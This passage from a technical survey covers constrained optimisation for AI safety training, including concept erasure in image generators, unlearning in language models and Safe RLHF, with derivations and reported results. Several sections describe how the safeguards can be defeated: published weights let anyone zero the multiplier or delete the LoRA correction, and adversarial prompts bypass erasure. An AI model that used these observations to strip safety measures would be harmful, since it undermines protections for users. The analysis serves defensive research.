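The method was tested on a small problem, predicting reoffending while limiting how much the predictions depended on gender and race. The augmented method's last model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary Lagrangian's and met the limits better.

### What Patronus minimises

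The Lagrangian of the Patronus problem would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_u,\,\phi\sim\Phi}\,S\bigl(p,\phi(M_\theta)\bigr)+\lambda\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_b}\max\{0,\,S(p,M_0)-S(p,M_\theta)\}-\varepsilon\Bigr)$$

Li and colleagues consider the limited problem difficult to solve and replace it with

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_u,\,\phi\sim\Phi}\,S\bigl(p,\phi(M_\theta)\bigr)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_b}\,S(p,M_\theta)$$

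The formula omits the original model's score $S(p,M_0)$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a fixed $\lambda$, neither omission changes the minimiser, because both terms are constant in $\theta$. However, without $\varepsilon$ there is nothing to compare the fidelity loss with, and so no basis for raising or lowering $\lambda$.

Dropping the $\max$ changes the problem, because gains on some benign prompts can then offset losses on others. If the defended model scores 3 points lower than the original on one prompt and 3 points higher on another, the average drop is zero under the replacement formula but 1.5 points under the original limit.

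The average drop is never smaller than the average net change, and the two are equal exactly when no benign prompt improves. So if the minimiser of the replacement has no gains on benign prompts, it also minimises the true Lagrangian for the same $\lambda$. If its average drop also equals $\varepsilon$, it solves the limited problem.

Patronus isn't guaranteed to avoid such gains. Li and colleagues keep training the U-Net on ordinary captioned photographs, using the average error in predicting noise, so a lower error on some photographs can offset a higher error on others. They protect the decoder better, with a term that penalises any difference from the original decoder's output. Their algorithm also recomputes the weights of the two losses at every step, but it uses only the gradients of those losses, so the weights don't depend on whether the model has exceeded a tolerance.

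### Why large models may have small gaps

The concave example has only one adjustable number. With a single set of weights, a large network could behave like one model on some inputs and like another on the rest, which would replace the coin flip. If so, the gap should shrink as the network becomes able to represent more functions.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, turned this idea into a bound. They compare the networks with a larger, convex set of functions and assume that some network lies within a distance $\nu$ of each function in the set. The losses are convex in the model's output, though not in its weights, and change by at most $M$ times any change in the output. Some network must also meet a slightly tighter limit with room to spare. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, give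 the bound in a form that, for one limit, reads

$$0\;\le\;P^*-D^*\;\le\;(1+\tilde\lambda)\,M\nu$$

where $\tilde\lambda$ is the price in the larger set of functions after tightening the limit by $M\nu$.

The proof uses the multiplier $\tilde\lambda$ to bound the duality gap for networks. There is no gap in the larger set of functions, where tightening the limit by $M\nu$ raises the optimal objective by at most $\tilde\lambda M\nu$. Replacing the best function under the tighter limit with a nearby network changes each loss by at most $M\nu$, so the network still meets the original limit and its objective rises by at most another $M\nu$. The dual value for networks can't be lower than for the larger set, because the minimum is over fewer candidates. The gap for networks is therefore at most $(1+\tilde\lambda)M\nu$. If $M\nu$ were 0.01 and $\tilde\lambda$ were 5, the gap would be at most 0.06.

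A strict limit has a large multiplier and so allows a larger gap. The formula is difficult to apply in practice because, according to Chamon and Ribeiro, the multipliers are hard to evaluate and standard estimates are often too loose to be informative.

Chamon and colleagues extend the result to losses that are not convex in the output either. Their main theorem covers classification, and continuous outputs require a stronger assumption about the losses. The extension requires being able to combine two functions by using one on part of the inputs and the other on the rest. It also requires that no single input has positive probability, which makes it possible to divide the inputs in any proportion. A common written prompt has positive probability, so prompts alone don't meet this second condition. An image generator also takes random noise as an input, which might be enough to meet it.

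*Everywhere Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for limits that apply to each example separately, the kind that would protect prompts about swimmers. The gap again shrinks as the model becomes richer.

*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out that a small gap makes the dual value a good estimate of $P^*$, but the model that minimises the Lagrangian may still break the limit. The paper bounds the violation in terms of how sensitive the problem is to changes in the multiplier. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) adds that, with non-convex losses, even a zero gap need not yield a single model that meets the limit. The dual solution may only determine an average over several models. In the coin example, the pair of models has an average fidelity loss of 0.5, but the ruined model has a loss of 1.

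These bounds have a larger problem when the weights are published, because they all assume that the losses depend only on the model's outputs. Resistance to fine-tuning also depends on the weights, as Rosati and colleagues showed by changing a language model's weights but not its outputs. The bounds can therefore apply to fidelity and direct prompting, but not to the rest of the attack set $\Phi$, so they give no reason to expect a small gap in the full Patronus problem, however large the network.

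### From distributions to network weights

A generative model is already a random device, so a mixture of two such models is another generative model. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, make use of this by choosing a distribution $p$ of generated data first and considering the weights later:

$$\min_p\;D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}(q_1\,\|\,p)\le c$$

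$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly $p$ matches another distribution. Here $q$ is the main training data, $q_1$ is other data that the model also has to match, and $c$ is the limit. The divergence is convex in $p$, so there is no gap as long as some distribution meets the limit with room to spare. The Lagrangian is a weighted sum of two divergences, and its minimiser is simply the weighted mixture of the data:

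$$p^*=\frac{q+\lambda^* q_1}{1+\lambda^*}$$

With $\lambda^*=4$, the model would draw a fifth of its samples from $q$ and four fifths from $q_1$. Tightening the limit raises the share of $q_1$.

This argument fails for network weights, because the distributions a network can produce don't form a convex set. Khalafi and colleagues instead bound the distance between the trained model and the ideal mixture. They assume bounded data, small errors in the denoising network, a network that can come within $\nu$ of any required denoising function, and limits that don't duplicate one another. The bound shrinks with more denoising steps, down to a floor that depends on $\nu$ and the denoising error.

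Their method, dual training, alternates between training the model at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier according to how much the model violates the constraint. In one test they trained a model on handwritten digits without any 9s, then fine-tuned it on 9s while requiring it to stay close to the earlier model. It learned the new digit and continued to draw the others, with an FID of 25.2. Without the limit it quickly overfitted to the 9s, and its FID was 45.9. Requiring the model to stay close to the earlier one is similar to the fidelity limit that a safety developer wants. The proof doesn't cover keeping a model away from unsafe data, because a limit that requires a large divergence from some data does not define a convex set.

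After dual training, the multiplier $\lambda$ stays fixed. Hadou and colleagues let it change while the model generates, in a method called primal-dual inference. They train one denoising network for a range of multipliers. At each denoising step, the sampler uses the current $\lambda$, estimates how far a batch of unfinished samples breaks the limits on average, and adjusts $\lambda$ accordingly. They prove that $\lambda$ ends up near its optimal value, up to errors in these estimates.

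In a simulated wireless network with 200 users, the method raised the feasibility rate from 85.6% without limits to 95.5%, while the average data rate fell from 2.96 to 2.80. Dual training became competitive only after an additional stage of training, which took more than ten times as many outer iterations. The method performed better than dual training when the limits changed after training.

The method would not protect published weights, though, because the multiplier is part of the sampling procedure and anyone who runs the model can hold it at zero. A detachable output filter has the same weakness. Hadou and colleagues held the multiplier at zero to produce a baseline, and the limits had no effect on the resulting samples. They tested the method on synthetic data, wireless networks and investment portfolios, not on images.

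### The argument over fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They object that these penalties miss solutions on concave fronts and that finding a suitable weight can require repeated training. In one example, a systematic search took seven complete training runs to find a weight that removed half of a network's parameters, whereas a constrained method can reach that target in one.

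They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave at most 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. They used the same 20 values as step sizes for updating the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, and 15 of them reached the 70% target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest penalised model that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5% to the running time in this task and under 2% in the other.

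The remaining objection to penalty weights is about accountability. If a developer states that the average fidelity loss must stay below half a point, other people can check whether it does, and they can see when the developer relaxes the limit. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much, but it can look like routine tuning.

There is a reasonable case for keeping penalties, and Ramirez and colleagues set out much of it themselves. A penalty may work better than a limit for a preference or for a proxy measure with no natural threshold. It works with standard training software and often gives acceptable results after moderate tuning. Constrained training can oscillate, and a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data, though penalised models have that problem too.

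The best theoretical support for penalties comes from *SURF* (2026). It considers problems with hidden convexity, which are non-convex in the model's parameters but become convex after a change of variables. For these problems, every point on the Pareto front can be reached with some choice of penalty weight. Researchers have proved hidden convexity for certain problems in control and reinforcement learning, among others. A defence that has to survive fine-tuning is very different from those problems, so it would be optimistic to assume that it has hidden convexity too.

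The fidelity limit in Patronus may be negotiable, because CLIP score is a proxy and few developers could say why an average loss of 0.5 points is acceptable and 0.6 is not. If one penalised run produces a model with good benign images, a developer who measures the loss and publishes the figure gives up little by not fixing $\varepsilon$ in advance. Penalties are much less attractive with several limits, because the developer has to tune the weights together. With separate limits for prompts about swimming, sculpture and medicine, trying every combination of 20 values for each weight would take 8,000 training runs.

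## How is the weight between safety and fidelity set during training?

Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of small steps, and each step needs a single direction in which to move the weights. A defence has two losses that usually pull in different directions, so some rule has to decide how much each one counts. With a fixed penalty the rule is a constant $\lambda$, and every step follows the gradient of

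$$L_{er}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{pr}(\theta)$$

The erasure loss $L_{er}$ is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted content, and the preservation loss $L_{pr}$ is low when its benign output is intact.

A constant weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose because the gradients change so much during training. The original model is already about as good on benign prompts as training can make it, so at the first step the preservation gradient is close to zero and even a large $\lambda$ has little effect. A few hundred steps later, the model has drifted, the gradient is large, and the same $\lambda$ may hold back erasure more than the developer wants. Choi and colleagues point out that the best constant also varies with the dataset and the share of the data to forget.

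### Dual ascent

A developer who has set a tolerance can measure whether the model exceeds it and correct $\lambda$ accordingly. Dual ascent alternates two operations:

$$\theta^+=\arg\min_\theta\,\bigl[U(\theta)+\lambda\,(C(\theta)-\varepsilon)\bigr],\qquad \lambda^+=\max\bigl\{0,\;\lambda+\beta\,(C(\theta^+)-\varepsilon)\bigr\}$$

The first step finds the best model for the current weight on fidelity. The second raises that weight if the model loses too much fidelity and lowers it if the loss is below the limit, with $\beta$ setting the size of the change.

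With a tolerance of 0.04, $\beta=10$ and a starting value of $\lambda=1$, the best setting in the one-dial model is 0.5, which gives a fidelity loss of 0.25. This loss exceeds the tolerance by 0.21, so $\lambda$ rises to 3.1. The loss at the new best setting is 0.059, so the next correction is much smaller and raises $\lambda$ to about 3.3. After ten corrections, $\lambda$ is 3.86, close to the correct value of 4, and the loss is 0.042.

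Fully optimising a neural network before every correction to $\lambda$ would take a complete training run each time. Entesari and colleagues avoid this in their primal-dual method for language models. They train at a fixed $\lambda$ for some warm-up epochs, then alternate one gradient step on the model's weights with one correction to $\lambda$, computing both from the same small batch of data. As long as $\lambda$ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus $\beta$ times the sum of all violations so far, counting slack as negative. $\lambda$ therefore stays high after the model returns within its limit, until enough slack has accumulated to cancel the earlier excess. This lag can make training oscillate.

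Entesari and colleagues also changed the forgetting loss. The model scores every word in its vocabulary each time it produces a word, and their loss is the squared gap between the highest score and the average. If four words have scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 2 and the loss is 9. The loss is zero only when all the scores are equal, which means the model picks words at random.

On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, the method made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget 10% of the data. The model scored 0.680 for general usefulness and 0.914 for forgetting, on scales from 0 to 1. Among the five other methods, the best forgetting score was 0.676, and that method scored only 0.514 for usefulness. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors scored 0.694 for forgetting, so part of the advantage is forgetting beyond what the task requires. Fluency, as rated by a judging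 model, fell from 9.8 to 7.8 out of 10 because the answers to forgotten questions had become incoherent.

The primal-dual method did less well on news articles. For a 13-billion-parameter model, a plain weighted sum with the weight set to 1 was slightly better at both forgetting and retaining. It scored 0.488 on retained material, against 0.452 for the primal-dual method, and both scored about 0.29 on the forgotten articles. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the primal-dual method forgot the most but also had the lowest score on retained material, 0.397, down from 0.555. The method limits the training loss on retained data, but that loss can evidently stay low while the answers get worse.

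None of this shows how much the adaptive weight contributed. All the competing methods used a weight of 1 and other forgetting losses, and the main comparison has no run that combines the new loss with a fixed weight, so the TOFU result could be due mostly to the new loss. The authors also say they lacked the resources for extensive tuning.

### A multiplier that can switch forgetting off

In SAUL, where Choi and colleagues require the forget loss $L_f$ to reach a threshold $\alpha$, the multiplier follows the rule

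$$\lambda^+=\max\bigl\{0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(\alpha-L_f)\bigr\}$$

This looks like dual ascent, but it comes from an augmented Lagrangian. Write $c=\alpha-L_f$ for the shortfall. While the multiplier is positive, the penalty is $\lambda c+\frac{\rho}{2}c^2$, and its gradient is

$$(\lambda+\rho c)\,\nabla c=\lambda^+\,\nabla c$$

An augmented step is thus an ordinary Lagrangian step with the multiplier already corrected. The quadratic term adjusts the weight for a shortfall in the same step instead of the next one.

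Suppose the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 10. A forget loss of 8 raises the multiplier to 0.7. If the loss then climbs to 12 and stays there, the multiplier falls by 0.2 per step and reaches zero on the fourth step. SAUL then skips the forgetting update and trains only on the data to retain. If that training brings the forgotten material back and the loss drops below 10, the multiplier rises and forgetting resumes.

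In SAUL, the multiplier $\lambda$ probably turns forgetting on or off more than it adjusts its strength. The method updates the weights with AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, and keeps separate running statistics for forgetting and retention. Multiplying all the forgetting gradients by the same factor therefore hardly changes the forgetting steps. A slow change in $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.7 would make little difference, but a fall to zero stops forgetting completely.

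SAUL has two other components: the separate statistics and sharpness-aware training, which computes each gradient at slightly altered weights. For forgetting, these are the nearby weights at which the model would most easily recover the material. Choi and colleagues tested the multiplier with and without these components, and also added it to other methods. The scores below are for forgetting 1% of TOFU and combine the percentages of correct answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts. In every case, the model answered almost none of the forgotten questions.

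| Method | Without the multiplier | With the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Separate statistics only | 61.9 | 64.8 |
| Sharp Min–Max | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Relearning-resilient unlearning | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| SAUL without sharpness-aware forgetting | 61.2 | 66.0 |
| SAUL | 57.3 | 72.8 |

The multiplier helped in every row, by 2.4 to 4.8 points in the first four and by 15.5 points in full SAUL. Most of the 15.5-point gain came from questions about real authors, where the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 71%. These authors resemble the invented ones the model had to forget, so questions about them are the language-model counterpart of prompts about swimmers. Sharpness-aware forgetting without the multiplier did worse than using neither, presumably because stronger forgetting does more damage when nothing limits it.

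This is much better evidence than a comparison of complete methods, but it doesn't show whether the gain comes from adapting the weight or from stopping early, because versions without the multiplier continue forgetting for all ten epochs. A fixed-weight run that stopped once the forget loss reached $\alpha$ would distinguish between the two explanations, but Choi and colleagues don't report one. If early stopping were enough, it would be a simpler solution.

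On a test of hazardous knowledge, SAUL reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on biology questions from 63.7% to 26.8%, and on cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 25.1%. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 58.1% to 54.2%, about the same as the 54.0% with the best competing method. Another competing method kept only 41.4%, but Choi and colleagues warn that this gap can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, since the methods differ in several ways.

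A test on the Harry Potter books shows how much the result depends on the threshold. A model retrained without the books scored 28.9 on questions about them, presumably through guessing or related information in its other training data. SAUL scored 0.8, but its score on material it was supposed to keep fell from 66.9 to 48.3, so a lower threshold might have been better.

### Balancing two gradients without a limit

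Li and colleagues found it difficult to assign suitable constants for Patronus and turned to the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), a method for training one model on several tasks. For an erasure gradient $g_{er}$ and a preservation gradient $g_{pr}$, it looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{0\le\gamma\le1}\;\bigl\|\gamma\,g_{er}+(1-\gamma)\,g_{pr}\bigr\|^2$$

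Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\gamma=\frac{(g_{pr}-g_{er})\cdot g_{pr}}{\|g_{er}-g_{pr}\|^2}$$

or the nearer end of the range if the result lies outside it.

Suppose the erasure gradient is $(3,0)$ and the preservation gradient is $(-1,1)$. Their dot product is −3. Because it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small step that follows one alone increases the other loss. The formula gives a weight of 5/17 for erasure and 12/17 for preservation, so the combined gradient is $(3/17,\,12/17)$. Its dot product with each original gradient is 9/17, so a small step that follows it reduces both losses by the same amount.

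Li and colleagues want safety and fidelity to improve together, or at least not to get worse, and the method achieves this. Because the calculation includes no tolerance, the method does not enforce the limit in their original problem.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, argue that equal improvement is the wrong aim for forgetting. Earlier training has already optimised the model for benign use but not for forgetting, so a method that must improve both can make little progress. In the extreme case, the preservation gradient is exactly zero. MGDA then gives preservation all the weight, so the combined gradient is also zero and the model never updates, even though a small erasure step would barely affect benign performance. Real training is less extreme because gradients from random batches are seldom exactly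 zero and optimisers such as Adam enlarge short steps, and Patronus did learn to reject unsafe prompts.

The result also depends on the scale of the losses, and scaling a loss up can reduce the progress made on it. If the erasure loss in the example is multiplied by 20, its gradient becomes $(60,0)$ and its weight falls to about 0.017. Both losses still improve by equal amounts, but the improvement in the erasure loss must now be divided by 20 to return it to its original units, so the true progress on erasure drops from 0.53 to 0.05. Patronus sums its fine-tuning-resistance loss over 20 simulated attack steps, and Li and colleagues' MGDA formula does not normalise the gradients. Using the average over the 20 steps instead of the sum could have shifted the balance considerably.

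### A limit on every step

Zhou and colleagues replace equal improvement with a small allowance for loss of fidelity at each step. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, use the same rule to erase concepts from a newer type of image model. Let a step change the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta d$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $d$ the direction. To first order, the erasure loss falls by $\eta\,g_{er}\cdot d$ and the preservation loss rises by $-\eta\,g_{pr}\cdot d$. The direction is the solution of

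$$\max_d\;\; g_{er}\cdot d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad g_{pr}\cdot d\ge-\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the allowance. The squared term keeps the direction from growing without bound. Apart from a constant, the objective is $-\frac12\|d-g_{er}\|^2$, so the problem amounts to finding the permitted direction closest to the plain erasure gradient.

This small problem is convex and has no duality gap, whatever the shape of the network's losses. Its Lagrangian is

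$$g_{er}\cdot d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2+\lambda\,(g_{pr}\cdot d+\kappa)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $d=g_{er}+\lambda\,g_{pr}$. If $g_{er}$ already respects the limit, $\lambda$ is zero and the step is pure erasure. Otherwise the limit must hold with equality, so that $g_{pr}\cdot g_{er}+\lambda\|g_{pr}\|^2=-\kappa$, and therefore

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{-g_{er}\cdot g_{pr}-\kappa}{\|g_{pr}\|^2}\right\}$$

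For the gradients $(3,0)$ and $(-1,1)$ with an allowance of 1, $\lambda=(3-1)/2=1$. The direction is $(3,0)+(-1,1)=(2,1)$, and its dot product with the preservation gradient is −1, which uses the full allowance. With no allowance, $\lambda$ would be 1.5 and the direction would be $(1.5,1.5)$, at right angles to the preservation gradient. Removing the conflicting part of one gradient is called gradient surgery.

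| Rule | Direction | Fall in erasure loss, per unit of step size | Rise in preservation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure alone | (3, 0) | 9 | 3 |
| Allowance of 1 | (2, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| No allowance | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 0 |
| MGDA | (3/17, 12/17) | 0.53 | −0.53 |

MGDA's direction is also shorter than the others, but even if it were scaled to the length of $(2,1)$, the erasure loss would fall by only 1.6.

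A fixed weight of 1 would also give the direction $(2,1)$, but the two rules differ when the gradients change. If the preservation gradient doubles to $(-2,2)$, the fixed weight gives $(1,2)$, which lowers the erasure loss by 3 and improves preservation by 2, although no improvement was required. Under the per-step rule, $\lambda$ falls to 5/8 and the direction is $(1.75,1.25)$, which lowers the erasure loss by 5.25 and again worsens preservation by exactly 1.

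### How the allowances add up

The limit applies to each step separately. If every step uses its full allowance, the total drift after $t$ steps can reach about

$$L_{pr}(\theta_t)-L_{pr}(\theta_0)\;\lesssim\;\eta\,\kappa\,t$$

To erase nudity, Jiang and colleagues use a step size $\eta$ of 0.001, an allowance $\kappa$ of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, which gives a total tolerance of about 0.001 on this loss. Training for twice as long would double it. A developer with a total tolerance of $\varepsilon$ could fix the number of steps $T$ in advance and set $\kappa=\varepsilon/(\eta T)$. Alternatively, the allowance could shrink during training. Zhou and colleagues assume in their convergence proofs that the allowances add up to a bounded total.

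The figure of 0.001 is only a guide, because its derivation leaves out the curvature of the loss and assumes plain gradient steps, whereas Z-Erase trains with AdamW. It also refers to the average squared change in the network's internal predictions, and no formula converts that into damage to images.

Both papers prove that the method converges to a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted combination of the two gradients is zero. This guarantee is weak because Z-Erase's preservation loss measures the difference from the original model, so the loss and its gradient are both zero at that model. The original model is therefore already a Pareto stationary point, and reaching one does not show how much the method has erased.

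### Estimating the multiplier from the change in loss

Calculating $\lambda$ exactly requires a separate gradient for each loss, which roughly doubles the computation. Zhou and colleagues found a way around this, and Jiang and colleagues adopted it. Substituting $d=g_{er}+\lambda g_{pr}$ into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, to be minimised:

$$\tfrac12\|g_{er}+\lambda g_{pr}\|^2+\lambda\kappa$$

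Its derivative is $g_{pr}\cdot d+\kappa$. The dot product normally requires the preservation gradient, but it also determines how much the preservation loss changes in one step, since $L_{pr}(\theta-\eta d)\approx L_{pr}(\theta)-\eta\,g_{pr}\cdot d$. Two loss values are therefore enough to estimate it, and one step of gradient descent on $\lambda$ becomes

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\beta\left[\frac{L_{pr}(\theta_{t-1})-L_{pr}(\theta_t)}{\eta}+\kappa\right]$$

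If the preservation loss rose by more than $\eta\kappa$ in the last step, $\lambda$ increases; otherwise it decreases. Each step then needs only one gradient, that of $L_{er}+\lambda L_{pr}$.

Adding up these updates shows that the estimate behaves differently from the exact rule. The intermediate losses cancel, and as long as $\lambda$ starts at zero, stays positive afterwards and the losses come from the same data throughout, after $t$ updates it is

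$$\lambda=\frac{\beta}{\eta}\Bigl[L_{pr}(\theta_t)-L_{pr}(\theta_0)-\eta\,\kappa\,t\Bigr]$$

The exact $\lambda$ depends only on the current gradients, so a model that has already drifted too far still gets a new allowance at the next step. The estimated $\lambda$ is proportional to the amount by which the total drift so far exceeds the total allowance so far. The estimated version seems better suited to a developer who cares about the final model, though the total allowance still grows with every step.

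The estimate is noisy. With Jiang and colleagues' settings, $\beta/\eta$ is 100, so a difference of 0.01 between two batches would change $\lambda$ by 1 even if the model hadn't changed. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by measuring the loss before and after each step on the same batch. They also tried a faster version that compares successive batches, and found it less stable.

### Does the adaptive weight make the difference?

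Zhou and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of the rules. They trained a small image classifier to forget one of ten classes, keeping the forgetting loss the same and changing only how they combined it with the retention loss. The rows below give the percentage of forgetting achieved, the accuracy on new images from the other nine classes, and the relative running time.

| Rule | Forgetting | Test accuracy | Time |
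|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 98.4 | 91.0 | 15.7 |
| Fast version of MGDA | 98.7 | 92.6 | 18.7 |
| Per-step limit, exact | 99.5 | 93.7 | 27.7 |
| Per-step limit, estimated | 99.6 | 94.3 | 18.4 |

Retraining from scratch gave 100% and 94.7%. The estimated version came closest and was 3.3 points more accurate than the fixed weight. Zhou and colleagues attribute its small lead over the exact version to greater stability when the gradients are noisy. Its dependence on total drift may be another reason. The test only mildly supports their argument that MGDA forgets too little, since the difference in forgetting is about one point. They also don't say in their comparison how carefully they chose the fixed weight, and a ten-class classifier is far simpler than an image generator.

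They also tested the method on Stable Diffusion. On a standard set of about 4,700 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, detections of exposed body parts fell from 608 to 6, compared with 13 for the next best method and 108 for ESD. The nudity test includes sample images but no fidelity score, so it doesn't show how the reduction affected fidelity.

Jiang and colleagues worked with Z-Image Turbo, a model with 6 billion weights that processes text and image in a single sequence, using the same weights for both. Ordinary erasure methods change the weights that handle the text, and in this model that reduced the images to noise. Z-Erase therefore trains a LoRA correction $\Delta W$ that applies only to the text part of the sequence, while the image part keeps using the original weights $W$.

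They used 4,703 prompts from the same collection to test for nudity, and 10,000 ordinary captions to measure fidelity:

| Model | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
| MACE | 199 | 28.75 | 30.48 |

UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which needs no training, removed slightly more nudity than Z-Erase but seriously damaged benign images, while Z-Erase left them almost unchanged on these averages. Z-Erase also reduced detections of violence from 1,086 to 324, the lowest of any method tested. But a quarter of the nudity detections remained, and with prompts designed to get around the erasure, the share of successful attacks rose from 10.5% to as much as 42.8%.

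The adaptive weight may have little to do with these results. When Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time, removing the preservation loss raised the FID from 26.46 to 30.04, so that loss clearly matters. A smaller allowance preserved more and erased less, as the theory predicts, while changing $\beta$ made hardly any difference. But they didn't run the same losses with a constant $\lambda$. Although the other methods in the comparison also had the text-only correction, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive weight, because those methods used different losses. Training took about 35 minutes per concept, compared with 20 for plain fine-tuning.

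Z-Erase has the same weakness as an output filter if the developer publishes the weights. The image part of the sequence still needs the original $W$, so the released model has to contain it, and anyone can delete the separate correction $\Delta W$.

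## What do language models show about training with a safety limit?

Chat models give a cleaner test of the multiplier than image models do, because researchers usually pose the problem in a form that has an exact solution. Safety is normally the limit. A reward model $r$ scores how helpful an answer is, a cost model $c$ scores how harmful it is, and training tries to solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\,[c(x,y)]\le h$$

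Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi$ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The reference model $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before this training, and $h$ is the limit on average harm. The divergence term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the model for moving away from the reference. In the previous section, $\beta$ stood for a step size.

### The best model for a given price

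For one prompt and a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})+\lambda h$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\bigl((r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta\bigr)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for $r-\lambda c$ and substituting the result into the Lagrangian gives

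$$\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)+\lambda h$$

Only the middle term depends on the model. It is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the best model for that multiplier.

What remains is a function of one number:

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log Z_\lambda(x)+\lambda h$$

The slope of $g$ is $h$ minus the average cost under $\pi_\lambda$. Its second derivative is the average variance of the cost divided by $\beta$, which can't be negative, so $g$ is convex. Because the original problem is a maximisation, $g$ is an upper bound on its optimal value, and the right multiplier minimises $g$. The duality gap is zero as long as some model's average cost is strictly below the limit.

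Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one safe and one unsafe. The reference model gives each a probability of one half, their rewards are equal, the cost function is 1 for the unsafe answer and 0 for the safe one, and $\beta=1$. The probability of the unsafe answer is then $1/(1+e^\lambda)$, which is 27% at $\lambda=1$ and 4.7% at $\lambda=3$. To meet a limit of 10% exactly, $e^\lambda$ must equal 9, so $\lambda=\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

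With $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier would be 0.22, so multipliers from different papers are not comparable. The same multiplier also applies to every prompt. At $\lambda=2.2$, if the unsafe answer to some prompt earned 3 more points of reward than the safe one, the model would still give the unsafe answer 69% of the time. Training can still meet a limit on the average if such prompts are rare.

### Safe RLHF

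*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of limit to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. Full instructions for a crime could therefore rank as more helpful than a refusal, so a separate cost model was needed to penalise the harm. Separating the two judgements also raised agreement among crowdworkers to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

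The cost model learned from the harm rankings and from labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, with a score of zero as the boundary. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Because safe answers have negative costs, they can then offset harmful ones. Developers can require a lower average by adjusting a constant.

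Training alternated between updating the language model and updating $\lambda$. After three rounds, with new adversarial prompts from the second round onwards, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers that human judges rated harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also rated the final model, Beaver-v3, 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons between the two. Each round also added new data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the limit.

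Dai and colleagues compared an adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but the adaptive multiplier still did better. The closed-form solution doesn't predict this, because the best model under a limit is also the best model for some fixed weight $\lambda$. They may not have tried the right weight, or the adaptive method may have helped the training itself.

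Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. Later theory partly fills this gap. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two primal-dual algorithms converge to the global optimum without a fitted reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every model that runs during training to meet the limits, including the slightly altered copies that collect feedback. This matters when members of the public supply the feedback, but a developer who trains in private and publishes only the final model needs only that model to meet the limit.

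### Calculating the multiplier before training

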